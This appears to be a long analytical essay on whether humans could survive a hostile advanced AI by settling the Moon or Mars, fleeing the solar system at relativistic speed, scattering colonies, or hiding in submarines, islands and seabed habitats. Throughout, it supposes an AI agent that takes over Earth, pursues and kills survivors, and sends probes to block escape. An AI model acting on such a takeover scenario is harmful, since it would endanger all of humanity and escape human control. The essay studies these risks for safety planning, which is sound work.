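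The Moon is easier to supply because it is close, but this also makes it a worse refuge. Les Johnson, a former chief technologist at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, points out in Vesti.bg's report that people on the Moon could get home or receive spare parts quickly if something went wrong. An agent's machines could make the same short trip, and a signal delay of 1.3 seconds would barely hinder an agent controlling things there from Earth.

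### What a colony would have to make for itself

Estimates of the population a refuge needs depend on how much its people must manufacture. Hanson's 100 people were to live by farming and foraging, and Jebari's 150 would have lived off a reactor and equipment that others had built. Neither option exists on Mars, where people cannot breathe outdoors. In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work that survival there would take with the hours available, and estimated that 110 settlers could be enough. Musk usually speaks of a million. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about industry, because a hundred people might keep simple equipment running but could hardly make their own microchips.

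Turyshev calculates that a town of 1,000 people whose population grows by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year, including 1.5 tonnes to replace what has worn out. If the town made nothing itself, it would have to stock about 6,500 tonnes of replacement equipment to get through one missed delivery. Deliveries of 3,000 tonnes a year would equip the town in about 13 years, but 1,000 tonnes a year would never be enough to equip it fully, because at full size more than that would wear out every year.

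Making this equipment on site instead of shipping it raises the town's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, or nearly 20 kilowatts per person. That is about 195 times the output of a proposed 100-kilowatt reactor for the Moon, which engineers have yet to qualify. Oxygen production would need a similar increase in scale. MOXIE, an experiment that made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, reached a peak of 12 grams an hour, about a third of what one person breathes. Residents would also need to pile 6.3 tonnes of soil on every square metre of roof to keep their cosmic-ray dose within Turyshev's chosen limit.

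A colony can make most of its equipment by weight and still be far from self-sufficient. In another of Turyshev's examples, a small factory with an output of 100 tonnes a year cuts the deliveries needed over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419. This would greatly help a colony on good terms with Earth, but the factory still needs 16 tonnes of imports a year at full output. The products that are hardest to make locally include sensors, bearings, seals, catalysts and medicines, and making more steel can't compensate for a lack of these. A colony that had cut its cargo link would need all of them, as well as the machines that make them.

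A lasting refuge in space would need children. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX's Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* calls it an untested assumption that humans can reproduce and thrive on another planet. One reason for doubt is gravity, which is 38% of Earth's on Mars and 17% on the Moon. In the mouse experiments that Turyshev cites, 67% of Earth's gravity was the lowest level tested that preserved certain measures of muscle health. Nobody knows what level people need, or how Martian gravity would affect a pregnancy or a growing child.

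A habitat floating in space could avoid the low gravity of the Moon and Mars by spinning. At two turns a minute, people living 224 metres from the centre would feel the equivalent of Earth's gravity. The habitat could be two smaller modules swinging around each other instead of one enormous wheel. But open space has no soil to dig up for shielding or raw materials, so everything would have to come from elsewhere. Supplying the habitat would be cheapest close to Earth, where distance would give it almost no protection.

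### Plans for the Moon and Mars in late 2026

Nobody has lived beyond Earth orbit for longer than a short expedition. Crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously for more than 25 years, but they have always received deliveries from Earth. NASA plans to land two astronauts on the Moon for about a week in early 2028.

In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) reports. He thought this could take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for Mars, because rockets can leave for the Moon every 10 days and engineers can therefore learn from their mistakes much faster.

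His dates deserve some scepticism. According to Scientific American, he suggested in 2016 that a Mars landing could happen by 2018, later moved the date to 2022, and in 2025 was aiming to send five uncrewed ships in 2026. By July 2026 Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, was reporting that SpaceX would let the late-2026 alignment pass without a mission. Vesti.bg reported the same month that Musk still hoped to send the first materials to the Moon and Mars before the end of the year. His latest forecast in that report is that self-sustaining cities will be operating on Mars between 2045 and 2055. The report also noted that Starship, the rocket these plans rely on, had not yet shown that it could refuel in orbit, which it must do to carry heavy loads to either place. In December 2026, OKDiario's *Elon Musk propone almacenar "todo el conocimiento de la Tierra"* carried a headline that SpaceX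 had caught a returning Starship upper stage for the first time.

Turyshev is more cautious. He thinks durable Moon outposts supplied from Earth are plausible within 10 to 20 years if funding continues, and that a first human expedition to Mars in that time is an optimistic possibility. Broad local industry would take several decades longer. He declines to give a date for a population that could carry on without Earth.

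In December 2026 Musk proposed something much easier, storing human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He suggested this on God Coded, a podcast from the magazine Tablet, after naming nuclear war and a rogue superintelligence among the things that could end the present civilisation. Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge* reports that he gave no precise timeline, budget or detailed technical plan. Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) says he suggested engraving text on stone with lasers, but Antipov (2026), in *Резервная копия цивилизации*, writes that he named no method.

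Storing archives on the Moon is certainly feasible. Antipov notes that the non-profit Arch Mission Foundation placed one there in February 2024, aboard a lander built by Intuitive Machines. But these archives would not shelter anyone. They would be useful to survivors who had lost modern technology and wanted to recover it, but those survivors could not fly to the Moon to read them, so copies buried on Earth would serve them better. And if an advanced agent had taken over Earth, lost knowledge would not be the survivors' main problem.

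### Whether a colony would be ready in time

Distance protects only people who have already left. This is central to the astronomer Michael Garrett's explanation of why we have found no signs of other civilisations, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). Garrett accepts that living on several planets would spread the risk, because if an AI destroyed the people on one planet, those on the others might survive and learn from what had gone wrong (although the planets could also fight each other). But he thinks AI advances much faster than spaceflight. Superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining society on several planets could take many decades or even centuries. AI depends mostly on computation, and its progress can speed up as AI systems improve themselves, whereas spaceflight is constrained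 by energy, materials and human bodies.

Garrett suggests that most civilisations destroy themselves in this gap, after only 100 to 200 years in which others could detect them. Under optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, so one or two. The lack of detected signals is only weak evidence for this. Garrett notes that biologists suggest far lower odds for life and intelligence, and with those odds the galaxy would be quiet even if AI were harmless. He also thinks machines would be especially good at spreading through space, so we would expect to see signs of them if they often outlived their makers. He therefore has to assume that the machines usually perish too. His comparison of how fast AI and spaceflight develop doesn't depend on this explanation of the silence.

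Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, reports that Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that AI would exceed human intelligence in five years and that humans would no longer be in charge in ten. By Musk's own forecasts, then, people would lose control around 2036, at least nine years before Mars has its first self-sustaining city. He could be wrong about either date, but Mars would be ready first only if AI developed much more slowly than he expects or the city were built much faster. So far, when he has been wrong about Mars, he has predicted things too early.

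Turyshev shows how much a late start reduces a colony's benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone on Earth dies in the next century, spread evenly over the years, and that a colony would survive such an event with 90% probability. A colony ready today would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.9 percentage points. If it takes 30 years to become independent, the reduction is 0.63 points, because 30% of the risk comes before it can help. Danger from AI may well come earlier than that. If the yearly risk halves every ten years and the total stays the same, only about an eighth of the risk remains after 30 years, and the colony's benefit falls to 0.11 points.

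He therefore asks anyone who wants a colony for survival to show its benefit against each threat, and to compare it with what the same effort could do on Earth, such as building a bunker or working to prevent the disaster. Let q be the chance that the colony carries on if Earth's population is lost, and e the share of such losses that the alternative on Earth would prevent. The colony's advantage is proportional to q − e. If it costs more than the alternative and q is no higher than e, money spent on it for survival alone is better spent on Earth. Suppose q is 0.9, e is 0.5, and the extra cost of the colony is a thousandth of the value of avoiding extinction. The colony is then worth building if the chance of the disaster is above 0.25%, or above 1% if q is only 0.6.

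Against advanced agents, q − e is often close to zero when the alternative is a bunker. A pursuer with good spacecraft would find both the colony and the bunker, so q and e are both low. An agent that does not care about small groups of people might spare both, in which case q and e are both high and the bunker is much cheaper. Mars has a clear advantage over a bunker only against an agent that makes the Earth unlivable but cannot or does not want to reach Mars, such as an AI that covers the Earth with factories and stops there. Such an agent is possible, but the colony would be safe from it only while it stayed on Earth, and most of the raw materials it might want next are in space.

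Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, similarly says that space refuges in general are not crazy, but that it is somewhat unclear whether they are the best use of the money. That seems fair for refuges from asteroids and pandemics. The case for refuges from AI is weaker, because of the timing and because a Mars colony would run on software shared with Earth. Turyshev lists shared software among the things that could make both places fail together, and recommends safety controls that work independently of it.

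### Harsh for people, easier for machines

Even a colony that was ready in time would have to face the agent in an environment that suits machines better than people. Robots have been working on Mars for decades, and no human has been there. A machine can wait in a vacuum with its power off, whereas a person in a leaking habitat could die within minutes. Garrett similarly lists vulnerability in harsh environments among the reasons an AI would not want to merge with biological bodies. Moving to Mars would take very little away from the agent, but people would be leaving the only planet that naturally provides the air, water and gravity they need.

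Space is hard on machines too. Radiation damages their chips, and they wear out and need spare parts. No robotic factory in space can yet maintain itself. According to Turyshev, the European Space Agency brought back only the fourth metal sample from a 3D printer on the space station in July 2026. An AI that tried to settle Mars with today's equipment would have many of the same supply problems as human colonists.

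The agent still has two advantages. If it has taken over Earth, it can use Earth's factories, while the colonists have only what they brought or built. Its task is also easier, because the colonists must keep air, water, power and food going every day for generations, while an agent that wants them dead has to cut off only one of these once, for longer than their reserves last. Spare systems and emergency training would make the colonists safer from accidents, but more equipment needs more maintenance, and a small population would probably have to leave much of that to robots and AI.

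## Flight: leaving the solar system faster than anything can follow

A colony on Mars stays in one place, and a pursuer would know where to find it. Some people, mostly in forum posts, have therefore proposed leaving the solar system so fast that nothing from Earth could ever catch up. *AI Safety without Alignment*, a post about restraining superintelligence with the laws of physics, includes a plan called "Escape". People would send human biological information, or anything else worth protecting, at or near the speed of light to the cosmic event horizon, the distance beyond which nothing that leaves Earth can ever arrive. The plan assumes only that a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. It is a last resort, because the senders could never reach the information again either. Another forum writer wanted to send a copy of himself on such a flight, although he was imagining a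 future in which AI had gone well.

In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider fugitives in general and ask what would happen in deep space when police chase criminals or powerful groups try to control weaker ones. They think the most likely options are to flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or to expand everywhere and claim as many resources as possible.

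### A plain chase

Over short distances, one can ignore the expansion of the universe. Suppose a ship leaves at speed v1 and a faster pursuer leaves T years later at speed v2. The ship is then v1·T ahead, and the pursuer gains on it at v2 − v1, so it catches up after

v1·T/(v2 − v1).

A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) with a 50-year lead is 5 light-years away when the pursuing probe starts. At 0.5c, the probe catches it after 12.5 years, 6.25 light-years from Earth. The table gives other cases, ignoring the time needed to speed up.

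| Ship | Lead | Pursuer | Pursuer's travel time | Distance from Earth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001c (roughly today's probes) | 100 years | 0.5c | 7 days | 0.01 light-years |
| 0.1c | 50 years | 0.5c | 12.5 years | 6.25 light-years |
| 0.5c | 50 years | 0.8c | 83 years | 67 light-years |
| 0.99c | 50 years | 0.999c | 5,500 years | 5,500 light-years |
| 0.99c | 50 years | Light | 4,950 years | 4,950 light-years |

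A slow ship gains very little from an early start, because it doesn't get far before the pursuer leaves. A very fast ship gains much more. Even a laser beam would take 4,950 years to reach the ship in the last row. Clocks on a fast ship run slow, so about 700 years would have passed for the people aboard by then.

The pursuer can also wait and build something faster. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers a race to a destination 200 light-years away. One group has 80% of a solar system's resources, uses them immediately and arrives in 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if the rival first spreads to nearby stars and uses their matter as fuel, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to gather fuel for at least 7 years, but if it gathers for more than 40, the other group is too far ahead to catch.

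People fleeing an agent that has taken over the solar system would be worse off than either group. The agent would have most of the resources from the start, and Sandberg finds that the side with more resources wins unless the other side surprises it. So he suggests that a weaker group may want to leave early and in secret.

### The cosmic event horizon

In a plain chase, a ship even slightly slower than its pursuer is always caught eventually. The expansion of the universe could change this, because an unknown cause called dark energy is speeding it up. If the acceleration continues, galaxies that are far enough apart will never be able to exchange even a signal.

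A horizon exists if light sent today can cover only a limited distance, however long it travels. *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* shows that this happens exactly when the integral of dt/a(t) from now to the end of time is finite, where a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size now. If dark energy were the only thing driving the expansion, the universe would double in size every 11.8 billion years. Measured in today's distances between galaxies, light would cover 8.5 billion light-years during the first doubling, half as much during the second, half of that during the third, and so on, so the total would approach 17 billion light-years but never reach it.

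The real universe also contains matter, so its horizon is slightly closer. Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not* puts the farthest reachable galaxy about 16 billion light-years away. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away to reach. We see them by light that left long ago and will never see them as they are now.

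A ship can still be in danger from Earth when the distance between them grows faster than light. Pössel (2019), in *Cosmic event horizons and the light-speed limit for relative radial motion*, explains that this is true for the recession speeds that astronomers usually quote for galaxies. A galaxy 15 billion light-years away recedes at about 1.1 times the speed of light, but a signal that left Earth today would still reach it eventually.

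Expansion also doesn't protect a ship that stays nearby. *Future and Origin of our Universe* notes that gravity will hold systems such as our own galaxy together, so expansion will never carry a refuge at another star in the Milky Way out of reach. A ship would have to travel millions of light-years before expansion helped it much, and even then its safety would depend on dark energy lasting. *The expanding universe* (2017) describes a model universe containing only matter, in which expansion keeps slowing. That universe has no event horizon, so light can eventually reach any object.

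### How much faster the pursuer can be

A coasting ship loses speed relative to its surroundings as the universe expands, because it gradually catches up with galaxies that are receding in the same direction. Its range is therefore limited. If only dark energy drives the expansion, the range is

(c/H)(γ − 1)/(γβ).

Here β is the ship's launch speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and H is the universe's expansion rate, with 1/H about 17 billion years. The ship's clocks run slow at launch by the Lorentz factor, γ = 1/√(1 − β²), which is 1.15 at β = 0.5 and 7.1 at β = 0.99.

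The table compares this formula with figures for the real universe. The first three figures are from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and the figure for light is from Sandberg's later paper. The formula gives ranges about a tenth too long, which makes little difference here.

| Launch speed | Range from the formula (billion light-years) | Range in the real universe (billion light-years) |
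| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5c | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.8c | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.99c | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Light | 17 | 15.4 |

Because the universe is expanding, a pursuer that leaves T years after the ship has its range reduced by the fraction HT, where H is the expansion rate. A ten-year delay reduces it by about 6 parts in 10 billion. The ship escapes for good only if its range is greater than the pursuer's reduced range. If the ship leaves at 0.5c with a ten-year lead, the pursuer must be less than about 8 centimetres per second faster. A million-year lead raises this limit to only 7.6 kilometres per second. Escaping a pursuer that leaves at 0.8c would take a lead of more than 10 billion years.

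If the pursuer travels at the speed of light, the ship's range is shorter than the pursuer's full range by a fraction of about 1/γ, where γ is the ship's Lorentz factor. To escape, the ship needs this fraction to be smaller than HT, the universe's long-run expansion rate multiplied by the ship's head start, so a ten-year lead requires a γ of about 1.7 billion. Getting one kilogram to that speed takes as much energy as the sun gives off in 0.4 seconds, which an agent or civilisation that had surrounded the sun with solar collectors could supply.

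The radiation left over from the Big Bang is a bigger obstacle. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculate that drag from it becomes serious at a γ of around 100 million, far below the γ required. Near that point, each photon can also produce an electron and a positron when it hits the hull. They estimate that a ship with a front of 100 square metres would have to run its engines constantly to keep its speed, using 250 trillion watts, more than ten times humanity's current power use.

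Armstrong and Sandberg are more hopeful about escape. They suggest that a group could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that pursuers would be too late by the time they knew its direction. They think this is more plausible if civilisation already spans several star systems. Fugitives who start ten light-years from the dominant group have at least ten years before it can see them leave, and any chase from its territory begins ten light-years behind. But on the figures above, the lead is permanent only if the pursuer can hardly go any faster than the fugitives.

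A ship that leaves first may stay ahead forever if it travels at a speed above which nothing can survive. Gas and dust in space could set such a limit because they hit a fast ship very hard. By Sandberg's formula, interstellar gas hits the front of a ship at 0.87c with about 34 times the power of sunlight at Earth. At 0.5c the power is still nearly twice that of sunlight, and the gas arrives as protons that can penetrate the hull. Sandberg points out that neither side has an advantage at the limit, so the outcome of each launch depends on chance failures along the way.

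Flight from the solar system is the best case for permanent escape, but people would find it hard to use. The speed limit depends on a vessel's materials and shielding, and a machine can probably tolerate more radiation than a person. The speeds of the fleeing and pursuing vessels would also have to match extremely closely.

People aboard would die before reaching the event horizon in any case. Yurtsever and Wilkinson point out that the distance a ship can cover in a given amount of ship time is roughly proportional to γ. Reaching the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, in 50 years of ship time would take a γ of about 50,000. At 0.99c the trip would take about 356,000 years of ship time. Andromeda is also close enough that gravity keeps it within a pursuer's reach.

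### The cost of leaving and of stopping

In Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan, machines would first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. They estimate that this would take only 31 years, because each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, would then launch probes towards other galaxies. In the case that needs the most energy, six hours of the swarm's power would send two fusion-powered probes at 80% of the speed of light towards each of about 760 million galaxies.

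A probe that wants to stop has to carry its own fuel for slowing down. The payload in these calculations is only 30 grams, including an AI and robot arms, and it would build everything else on arrival. To bring that to a halt, a probe needs the following launch mass:

| Speed | Matter–antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5c | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
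| 0.8c | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | More than the mass of Jupiter |

None of these rockets exists, nor does a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg also give a far more conservative payload of 500 tonnes. Braking against a galaxy's magnetic field could save most of the fuel, but they leave this out of their estimates to be cautious.

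A ship with a human crew would be heavier. Armstrong and Sandberg say only that it would weigh thousands of tonnes. If it weighs 5,000 tonnes on arrival and slows down with a fusion rocket, it must weigh 16,400 tonnes at launch to travel at 0.1c. Launching it would take 12 years of humanity's present energy use, even with no losses. To travel at 0.5c, it must weigh 3.4 million tonnes at launch, which would take about 78,000 years of that energy use. A pursuing machine with a 30-gram payload could reach 0.5c and stop at its destination using about four hours' worth. Even with the 500-tonne payload, it would need only a tenth of the energy the crewed ship needs.

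A machine sent to destroy the ship would not have to stop. In the first chase, the 0.5c pursuer closes on the 0.1c ship at 0.42c, so each kilogram of the pursuer would hit with the energy of 2.2 million tonnes of TNT. The crew's best defence might be to change course at random. Changing the ship's sideways speed by one metre per second would move it 315,000 kilometres off its original path in ten years, a distance the pursuer would cross in 2.5 seconds. To hit the ship, the pursuer would have to spot it well before the last moment and have enough fuel to turn towards it.

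Dust endangers both small probes and crewed ships, but it is easier to send spares when the vessels are small. At 0.99c, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with about the energy of an exploding grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe one square centimetre across can survive anything smaller, and they plan to send 40 to each galaxy so that one should arrive. At the dust density they use, one such probe would meet a dangerous grain about every 3.8 billion light-years. A crewed ship with a front of 100 square metres would meet one about every 3,800 light-years, although it could carry a thick shield.

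These figures apply to the space between galaxies. Sandberg told MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, that a fast spacecraft is much more likely to hit dust in the plane of our galaxy, and the crew would have to cross some of that dust before reaching intergalactic space.

### Sending information instead of people

Stored information is much easier to send than people. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom as the ones and zeros, could hold all the world's data and a copy of the connections in every brain in Britain. On the same assumptions, about 130 grams would hold the brain connections of everyone alive. This is a theoretical limit on storage, and nobody can read a living brain in that detail. A collection of human genomes, which people can already read, would weigh much less.

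The information could also travel as a radio or laser signal. Nothing can overtake a signal, so this is the only version of "Escape" in which the cargo is certain to stay ahead. But if the agent sends its own signal ten years after the human one, it will still reach almost every galaxy the human signal can reach, only slightly later. The exceptions are galaxies that pass out of reach during those ten years. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count of galaxies, there are about a dozen of these, all at the very edge of the reachable universe. The human signal would take at least 360 billion years to reach one of them, and by then the expansion of the universe would have stretched green light into radio waves nearly a kilometre long.

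One reply to the forum post suggests beaming out detailed information about humanity in the hope that somebody picks it up. This is a reasonable way to leave a record and would cost far less than a crewed ship, but it would not give anyone a refuge.

A probe could also carry equipment for making people from the information. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) mentions colony ships that would grow and raise humans from embryos or even from genetic material alone. No adults would be aboard, so machines would have to find a site, build a habitat and bring up the first children. A system that could do all this might be an advanced agent, and the people who sent it could not correct its mistakes.

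### Whether the pursuer has to find the ship

The departure would be hard to hide. A fixed launcher leaves no exhaust trail, but it is a very large machine in a solar system that the agent controls, and the agent could learn from its records where it was pointed. A ship that burns fuel gives off light and heat while its engines run. Slowing the 5,000-tonne ship from 0.1c over a year would release energy at about six times humanity's present rate of use. This would be extremely faint from four light-years away, but an agent that knew the ship's likely destination could point its telescopes there.

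Going faster can make a ship easier to detect. Yurtsever and Wilkinson calculate that a large object moving close to the speed of light would scatter radiation left over from the Big Bang and change its frequency in a recognisable way. They think astronomers could pick this up from far away with existing technology. At a tenth of the speed of light, the effect would be tiny.

If the agent doesn't know the direction of flight, the number of possible destinations is an obstacle at first. At Sandberg's figure of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, about 2,000 stars lie within 50 light-years of the sun. Sending a 20-kilogram fusion probe to each at 0.5c would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. An agent that controlled only the Earth might have better uses for that much energy. The collector swarm around the sun could supply it in a few millionths of a second.

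An agent with a swarm would not need to search for the ship, because it could send a probe to every star in the Milky Way using about 18 minutes of the swarm's power. Sending a thousand probes to each star, to allow for losses to dust, would take less than two weeks of power. With the 500-tonne payload, one probe per star would take about 590 years of power, a large commitment but a feasible one for an agent that plans over long periods.

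Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a dominant group that wanted to stop others from escaping could send "police probes" ahead to most of the universe, even if it had no other use for those places. The fugitives would then arrive to find a probe already there. The agent might also spread for its own reasons, such as wanting raw materials, and come across the fugitives without chasing them.

### The case for scattering

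Fugitives could instead send many ships in different directions and found new colonies as fast as they can. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest such a mass exodus, reasoning that a dominant group might not catch every ship. Each ship that escapes could found more colonies, so the agent would have to keep catching fugitives until none were left.

In a simple model, each colony has probability p of founding two more before the agent destroys it, and otherwise founds none. If p is 0.5 or less, the colonies eventually die out. If p is 0.6, a single first colony has a one in three chance of starting a line that never ends, and if p is 0.8, the chance is three in four. Sending ten ships to found separate colonies raises the chance that at least one line lasts to 98%, even when p is 0.6. The model leaves out the possibility that a single cause destroys many colonies.

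Wright and colleagues, astronomers who search for alien civilisations by their waste heat, argue that dispersal is very hard to reverse. Once a species has spread to several stars, its colonies can replace one another, and it can keep expanding as long as colonies usually launch successful ships more often than they die out. They argue that even self-copying machines built to hunt down life across the galaxy would eventually become ineffective, because colonies on the far side would have had millions of years to advance before the machines arrived.

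However, this gives the colonists much more time than they would have against a fast pursuer. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so hunters at 0.5c could cross it in roughly 200,000 years, and they could improve on the way. Wright and colleagues concede that hunters which grow and adapt might succeed, but say such machines would then count as an intelligent civilisation spanning the galaxy. That is enough for their question, which is whether intelligent life of some kind fills galaxies, but the machines would still have replaced the people.

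In their model of slow expansion, a civilisation could fill the galaxy within a billion years using ships no faster than today's probes, even if each colony launched only one every 10,000 years, because the stars themselves move and mix. This would help slow-moving refugees spread, but here too a slow-moving agent would have the same advantage.

The light-speed delay between stars may be the colonists' best protection. Wright and colleagues argue that no ruler could control colonies so distant that a signal takes more than a lifetime to reach them. If this applies to an advanced agent, its distant copies might develop different aims, and some might stop hunting people or have reasons to leave them alone. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation can avoid much of this drift by sending probes directly to their final destinations. No colony would then be more than about two steps from the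 original, and each probe could carry the same fixed instructions. But an agent that depends on fixed instructions may adapt less well to whatever the colonists invent. People have no comparable way to keep their descendants from changing, although they may not need one just to survive.

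## Concealment: undersea habitats, submarines and hidden places

People who cannot outrun an agent might still hide from it. The usual suggestion is to hide in the sea, where several navies already operate nuclear submarines whose positions are secret.

### Submarines as refuges

The most detailed proposal is *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), by Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation and Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University. They suggested converting old missile submarines, ideally the US Navy's Ohio class. An Ohio has a crew of 155. Its reactor can run for 15 to 20 years without refuelling and powers machines that make oxygen and fresh water from the sea. The surrounding water also carries away waste heat, a serious problem for a deep bunker. Turchin and Green say most submarines can survive at a depth of 400 metres and one Russian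 boat with a titanium hull could dive to 1,250.

An Ohio-class submarine used as a refuge would carry food and other supplies in place of its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes in all. If each person needs 5 kg of supplies a day, 1,416 tonnes would last the crew 1,827 days, or five years. Turchin and Green think five years is also about the longest a submarine can go without an overhaul in port, because hulls corrode, barnacles grow on them and equipment breaks.

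This calculation considers only weight. The 24 missiles, each about 13.6 metres long and 2.1 metres across, take up roughly 1,130 cubic metres, so the supplies would have to be denser than water to fit in the same space. At half a tonne per cubic metre, a plausible density for packed food, the space would hold about two years' worth. That amount would still last five years if people got by on 2 kg a day, the low end of the paper's range.

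Turchin and Green also describe more ambitious versions. Their estimates are rough and not entirely consistent. For example, their table of stages lists six months of independence for a converted submarine, but their missile calculation gives five years.

| Version | People | Time without the surface | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing submarines with extra supplies and more women in the crew | About 1,000 in total | 4 months | Up to $100 million |
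| One old submarine, converted | 100 to 300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One new submarine built as a refuge | 200 to 500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| One very large "ark" | 2,000 to 5,000 | 10 to 100 years | $20 billion (elsewhere in the paper, up to $100 billion) |
| About ten new submarines, each with an island port | 2,000 to 5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

They think such refuges could help humanity survive engineered pandemics, radioactive contamination, a short period of extreme warming, impacts from asteroids 1 to 10 km across, huge volcanic eruptions and gamma-ray bursts. But they put the chance that submarines would save humanity in such an event at only 1 to 10%.

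They agree with Beckstead about superintelligence, calling a malicious one "always overkill", and they expect submarines to provide little defence against AI in general. They make an exception for a much weaker threat, a computer virus with some elements of AI that turns military drones, cars and household robots against people. The machines would stop once they ran out of energy and nobody was making more of them. A submarine could wait in deep, remote water until then, much as the prey in Gause's test tube outlasted a predator that starved.

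The plan also assumes that the crew will eventually come ashore. Turchin and Green say it makes sense only if some habitable land survives, and they expect the settlers to need nearly 300 years, at best, to reach a population of one million. Like Hanson's farmers, the settlers would live in the open all that time. Submarines could therefore hide people from an agent that fails within about five years, but the plan would not protect them from one that lasts longer.

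### Islands

Turchin and Green are slightly more hopeful about islands. Their later paper, *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, suggests that a hostile AI might not devote the resources needed to seek out and kill small groups in remote places if they pose no immediate risk to it, though the AI's calculation might change over time. Their favourite candidate is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It has about 45 residents at a scientific station, 3,000 sheep and no airport, and the nearest permanent settlement of any size is about 3,000 km away.

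Even a remote island can be found. Satellites now photograph almost all of the Earth's land every day, and the images could reveal the fields, buildings and boats that a few hundred people need. Turchin and Green mention that German ships used remote southern islands as secret bases in the Second World War, and that the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check for them. An island refuge is safe only while searchers have no interest in it, so it depends on toleration.

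### Habitats on the seabed

A submarine moves, makes its own air and water, and has a strong hull that keeps the inside at surface pressure. Most seabed habitats so far have instead stayed in one place and taken their air from the surface. The air inside is at the same pressure as the water outside, so the crew can swim in and out through a hole in the floor.

At 17 metres down, that pressure is about 2.7 times the pressure at the surface. After a day or so, the crew's bodies have absorbed as much gas as they can hold, so the crew can stay for weeks without needing longer to decompress. But they can't leave quickly, because coming up safely takes most of a day from 17 metres and about a week from 200. The pressure may also significantly affect mental abilities, according to *An aquanaut comes home* (Musilova, 2026), an account of a five-day stay under water.

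The main new project is Vanguard, built by the British company DEEP. DEEP unveiled it in Miami in October 2025 (AFP, *Underwater 'human habitat' aims to allow researchers to make weeklong dives*, 2025) and announced in June 2026 that it was on the seabed off the Florida Keys (DEEP, *Vanguard installed at Tennessee Reef*, 2026). Florida is paying for six research teams to use it between November 2026 and June 2027 (El Día, *Un hogar bajo el mar para vivir y trabajar*). DEEP hopes to later build habitats deeper than 200 metres.

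| | Depth | Stay | People | What came from the surface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMS Vengeance, a British missile submarine (2026) | Secret | About 217 days | About 140 | Radio messages |
| SeaPod Alpha Deep, Panama (2024–25) | 11 metres | 120 days | 1 | The pod extends above the water |
| Vanguard, Florida (from 2026) | 17 metres | 5 to 7 days planned | Up to 4 | Air, power and communications |

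The German engineer Rüdiger Koch set the 120-day record for living in a fixed underwater habitat. His pod had living areas above and below the water, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest time spent living in an underwater fixed habitat (male)*. Geo News' *German man sets world record living for 120 days underwater* reports that he had at least one visitor, a journalist. Vanguard depends on the surface even more, and its buoy could help searchers find the crew. The buoy supplies breathing gas, power and communications, according to New Atlas' *Habitable underwater pod blows open new world of subsea exploration*. La República's *EE. UU. vuelve a llevar humanos al fondo del mar* (2026) reports that human waste goes back up for treatment.

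Vanguard is a research station, but its limits show how far anyone is from building a hidden town on the seabed. Progress has also been slow. In 1965, Jacques Cousteau's third Conshelf habitat housed six people at 100 metres for three weeks, which is deeper and longer than anything planned for Vanguard.

A very deep habitat would need a strong hull like a submarine's, because at 4 km every square metre carries about 4,000 tonnes of water. The American research submarine Alvin can reach 6,500 metres, but it holds only three people for a matter of hours. One possible compromise, which the novelist David Brin suggested to Turchin and Green, is a submarine paired with a larger submersible base moored in the sea. The submarine would supply power and transport, and the base would provide room to live and grow food.

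### What 217 days under water required

Submarines have a much better record. In 2017 Turchin and Green gave three months as the longest known stay under water. HMS Vengeance returned on 15 November 2026 after about 217 days, although Fakti's *British Submarine Carrying Trident Missiles Sets Record* notes that the Ministry of Defence has not confirmed the number.

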